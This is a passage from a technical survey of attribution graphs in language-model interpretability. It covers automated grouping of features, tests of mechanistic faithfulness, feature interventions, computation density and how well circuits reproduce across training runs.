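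ADAG also labels the clusters automatically. One language model proposes descriptions of a cluster, and another tries to predict the cluster's numbers from each description. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. For eight groups formed by people, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored about as well as an expert's (0.77 versus 0.78), and the automatic descriptions of output effects scored better (0.81 versus 0.65). However, the comparison favours ADAG because it could use the best of 20 attempts.

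Arora and colleagues applied ADAG to about 150 versions of a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about medication. One cluster of neurons responded to the word "pills". Silencing it raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, so these neurons apparently help the model respond safely. Silencing them also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

Birardi and Paulo instead observe how features behave on four or five additional probe prompts, which a language model writes about the concepts in the original prompt. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role according to where it is most active. For example, the rules classify one feature in the Dallas graph as promoting the word "capital". The feature was most active on "is", which could mean that it detects that word, but on the probes it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital".

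For the Dallas prompt, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-annotated graph on Neuronpedia scored 0.70 and 0.30, but it had only 21 features in five supernodes, so the automatic graph's higher scores are unsurprising. A fairer comparison used the groups to redirect the answer from another state's capital to Austin. This worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones, although human annotations were available only for the Dallas side of each swap. In a test that used only automatic groups, the success rate was 73% for capitals but 19% for the first names of painters.

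The simplest approach is to give a language model a description of each feature and ask it to group the features into supernodes. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, this recovered a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. The groups scored as well as human-made ones on automated measures of interpretability. This is a limited test, because a language model can state that Dallas is in Texas without seeing the graph, and may form a group to fit that answer. The study also applied the method to 200 graphs for prompts from Wikipedia and had a language model flag those worth a person's attention. The intermediate steps in these graphs are not known in advance, so an annotator can't simply form groups to fit an expected answer.

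## Testing the connections that an attribution graph shows

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, a path runs from "Dallas" through Texas features to "Austin". The argument that the language model itself works this way has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The local replacement model gives the same output as the language model on this prompt.
2. The edges are exact for the local replacement model.
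3. Therefore, the language model computes its answer along the paths in the graph.

The first two statements are true by construction, but the third is true only if the two models also use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues call this property mechanistic faithfulness, and testing for it requires experiments on the language model itself.

### Same output, different mechanism

The corrections that make the outputs match are fixed for one prompt, so they may no longer fit once an activation changes. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4. A correction of 1 makes the match exact. If a change earlier in the network then lowers the MLP's output to 2 and the transcoder's prediction to 3, the local replacement model still adds 1 and gets 4. Its error is now 2, while the transcoder's error without the correction is only 1.

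Without corrections, the top tokens matched in only about half of the tests on the 18-layer model, but even a perfect score would not prove faithfulness. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show this with a small network whose mechanism they set by hand. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and it checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

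e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Each pair that differs contributes 1 to the sum, so i is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

A single layer can also compute i on all 16 possible inputs, as the sum of four neurons of the form ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each combination of signs. On an input outside that set, such as a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the two-layer network gives 1 and the single layer gives 0.

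When Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 16 inputs, it learned a shortcut of this kind. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, while no second-layer feature was ever active. The reconstruction was perfect, but the real network can't produce the answer without its second-layer neuron. A per-layer transcoder kept both steps.

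The sparsity penalty favours such shortcuts because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features have lengths that add up to 4. Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the length of each decoder vector separately. A reader who tried this on a Qwen 3 model reported little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, uses a network that computes absolute values to show that a per-layer transcoder's mechanism can also differ from the original network's.

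### Changing features in the language model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph is only a hypothesis until someone tests it with an intervention. In the Dallas example, researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and put California features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Ameisen and colleagues typically set every feature in a group to the negative of its original activation. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers. Adding the change at each one during a run could count some effects twice, because a change in layer 2 may already alter the MLP output in layer 3. They avoid this with constrained patching, which calculates the new MLP outputs in advance for a chosen range of layers. If a feature's activation goes from 2 to −2 and its decoder vector for a layer is d, that layer's MLP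 output changes from m to m − 4d. The program holds the outputs in the range at these values, and the language model then computes the later layers with attention patterns still fixed at their original values.

Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. Inhibiting A will almost certainly inhibit B, because the experiment uses the same vectors and attention patterns that determined the edge. The more informative result is whether C and the token also respond. By default, Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer uses a different method, iterative patching, which recalculates the features inside the range. This includes knock-on effects there, but errors can build up as the program repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

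In the acronym graph, suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" group, as the graph predicts. Suppressing the "say _A" group barely affected the output until the researchers set it to −5 times its original value. They explain that this group has only one feature and acts mostly through "say DA_".

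Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model assigns "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph has one path from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from the name to basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group strongly affected the score for "basketball" but affected the other group much less. This supports the claim that the paths run in parallel.

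The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku also has parallel paths. One works out the last digit, with features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and the others estimate the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. This supports the separation between the last-digit path and the size estimate. The results do not support the explanation that, after the intervention, the model adds the remaining digit to itself. That would account for 98, since 9 + 9 = 18, but suppressing "ends in 9" should then give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, and the model answered 91.

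These interventions test the direction of an effect better than its size. For each group in the acronym graph, the researchers chose the range of layers that suppressed the output most. They used negative activations because setting activations to zero was often not enough to change the prediction. The transcoder never produces negative activations, so the intervention may also put the model in an unusual state.

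### How accurately the graphs predict effects

Ameisen and colleagues also silenced each feature in the graph on 20 prompts and measured the change in later features of the language model. The average rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good evidence that the graph identifies important connections. However, the comparison ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether the graph distinguishes excitation from inhibition. Some of the agreement on direct effects is also automatic.

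A second test applied the same change to the language model and the local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes in their activations. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the resulting changes was about 0.8. At that similarity, even the best rescaling of the replacement model's change would leave 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the language model's squared change unexplained. The more detailed results in the appendix range from about 0.6 to 0.8, and at 0.6 the unexplained share is 64%.

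The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger dictionaries didn't solve the problem and were slightly less faithful in some tests. A connection between nearby layers therefore has better support than a path through many layers.

*DifFRACT* (2026) describes a related test on the image generator FLUX.1. The researchers silenced single features in the original model and compared the effects on 86 target features with the graphs' predictions. They report accuracy comparable to that of Ameisen and colleagues, but they chose the targets from their own case studies rather than from a random sample.

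### What the graph leaves out

Because the graph takes attention patterns as given, it can miss the most important part of a computation, as with the "Aunt Sally" prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on tokens after "(B)", but it did not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. A separate investigation found three features that appear to be active on correct answers, and interventions showed that they were crucial. The researchers think these features influence attention, but they don't know the full mechanism.

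Constrained patching can't reveal this gap, because it also holds the attention patterns fixed. Explaining attention would require considering pairs of features, one at each of two tokens. If each token has 100 active features, a single pair of tokens gives 10,000 pairs of features.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the model's answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +2 from a question and −3 from the features for Michael Jordan. Its total input is −1, so it is inactive, and the graph shows neither the feature nor its suppression. To find such features, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and examined features that were active on at least one of them.

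Error nodes can also hide a mechanism, as they did for the malware request with scrambled spelling. They have less influence in other graphs. Draye and colleagues report completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. But a high score doesn't show that the features match the model's own steps. The cross-layer transcoder of the small two-layer network skipped one of the network's steps even though it reconstructed every output perfectly.

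### Connections across all prompts

Virtual weights could show which connections a model uses in general, but many of these weights are interference between features that are never active together. Some interference is unavoidable in a shared residual stream. If 10 million features had random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, a typical dot product would be about 0.03, but tens of millions of the 50 trillion pairs would exceed 0.15 by chance.

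Ameisen and colleagues checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in this text. Some of these pairs might be active together on rarer text. A graph for a single prompt avoids such connections because it includes only features active on that prompt.

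Weighting the connections by joint activity reduces the interference, but it also gives high ranks to some connections with tiny virtual weights. Studying a narrow task can also help. Among the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most connections were interpretable. For example, the features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both connect to features that promote numbers ending in 5.

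### Pruning, grouping and preferred stories

Researchers choose how much of a graph to prune, which features to group and what to call the groups, and these choices can lead them to find the story they expected. Labels can be wrong even for simple features. Ameisen and colleagues mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents sums ending in 5 when they looked only at examples of text. They could correct the mistake by plotting the feature's activity on every two-digit addition, but no such complete check exists for other features, such as those related to refusals.

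The parts that researchers choose to interpret may also explain little of the model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the circuits interpreted in one earlier study had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's full performance on the task when everything outside the circuit is held at average values.

The reply to this objection is that an intervention can still contradict a preferred explanation. The predicted answer of 92 in the addition experiment is an example. Interventions are more convincing with a control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each labelled group with a random set of features from outside the groups, with the same number in each layer. If changing the random features has the same effect, the grouping adds nothing. If only the labelled group has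 an effect, its features matter more than others, though the explanation may still be incomplete.

### Is the computation too dense for a small graph?

A small graph can't fully explain a model's computation if that computation is spread over a very large number of connections. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, measured how widely computation is spread in ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their graphs show attention heads, MLPs and residual connections at each token, not sparse features. For 100 tokens, the graph of a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has about 5 million connections.

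The method starts at the last token in the last layer and builds a subgraph by repeatedly adding the available connection that contributes the largest share of its target's input. It then sets all other connections to zero and compares the resulting token probabilities with those of the full model. The difference is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If the full model gives three tokens 50%, 30% and 20%, and the subgraph gives them 90%, 10% and 0%, the difference is 0.4, although both have the same top token.

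About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely token. With 1%, the subgraph recovered 40% to 60% of the probability, and recovering more required about ten times as many connections. A small set of connections therefore seems to produce the models' main prediction, while many others refine it.

This limits what an attribution graph can explain, but small graphs can still be useful because their usual purpose is to explain one likely token. The percentages don't translate directly into numbers of features, since a single MLP connection can contain many features. Kervadec and colleagues select connections by the size of their contribution, so a better method might find smaller subgraphs.

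Reproducing the top token is still a weak test, since a small subgraph might produce the right word partly because that word is common. Kervadec and colleagues found that the models needed fewer connections to predict common words, and concluded that the smallest subgraphs mainly capture simple statistics such as word frequency. They suggest 0.1% as a rough minimum for a faithful circuit in their kind of graph.

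### Do other methods and training runs give the same graph?

Lange and colleagues compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B. All layers contributed about equally to the output with per-layer transcoders, whereas nearly all contributions came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder. One would expect this result if the cross-layer transcoder skips intermediate steps, but the result doesn't prove that it does.

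The two methods also gave different explanations of how the model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorization. The per-layer graph also included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

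The result for the invented licence is strong evidence that the verb features do more than recall the MIT licence, but it doesn't show that the rest of the per-layer graph is correct. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the model's true computation for this prompt, and that some of the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the per-layer transcoder.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of per-layer transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting weights within each pair. About 9,800 features had a close match in the second run when the transcoders had 32,000 features each, and only about 22,000 did when they had a million each. Many of the recurring features closely matched a single MLP neuron in both their encoder and decoder vectors.

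The researchers also compared how the MLP and a transcoder respond to small changes in their input. They calculated the Jacobian of each, a table of how much each output coordinate changes per unit change in each input coordinate. The cosine similarity between the two tables was about 0.3. It was the same when they used only the transcoder features that matched neurons, but about 0.05 when they used only the other features.

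In graphs from 12 of 13 open transcoders, features that match neurons make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers, but their share is lower in early layers. Later nodes may therefore be more reliable, although the Jacobian test covers only small changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found preliminary evidence in two cross-layer transcoders that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron. This fits the concern that cross-layer features skip steps.

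Other kinds of circuits vary too. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeatedly searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that compares the size of two numbers, using different search settings. Of 32,491 possible connections between model components, 464 appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of them.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports more agreement for sparse-feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B. Two searches on different random samples of examples gave circuits whose edges had a Jaccard similarity of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The steering vectors built from these circuits were much more alike, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Averaging over many features makes the vectors insensitive to the exact edges, so successful steering is not evidence that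 each edge is right.

Graphs for different prompts can also share important features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models represent concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. The less important parts of the graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted a concept appeared in that concept's graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.
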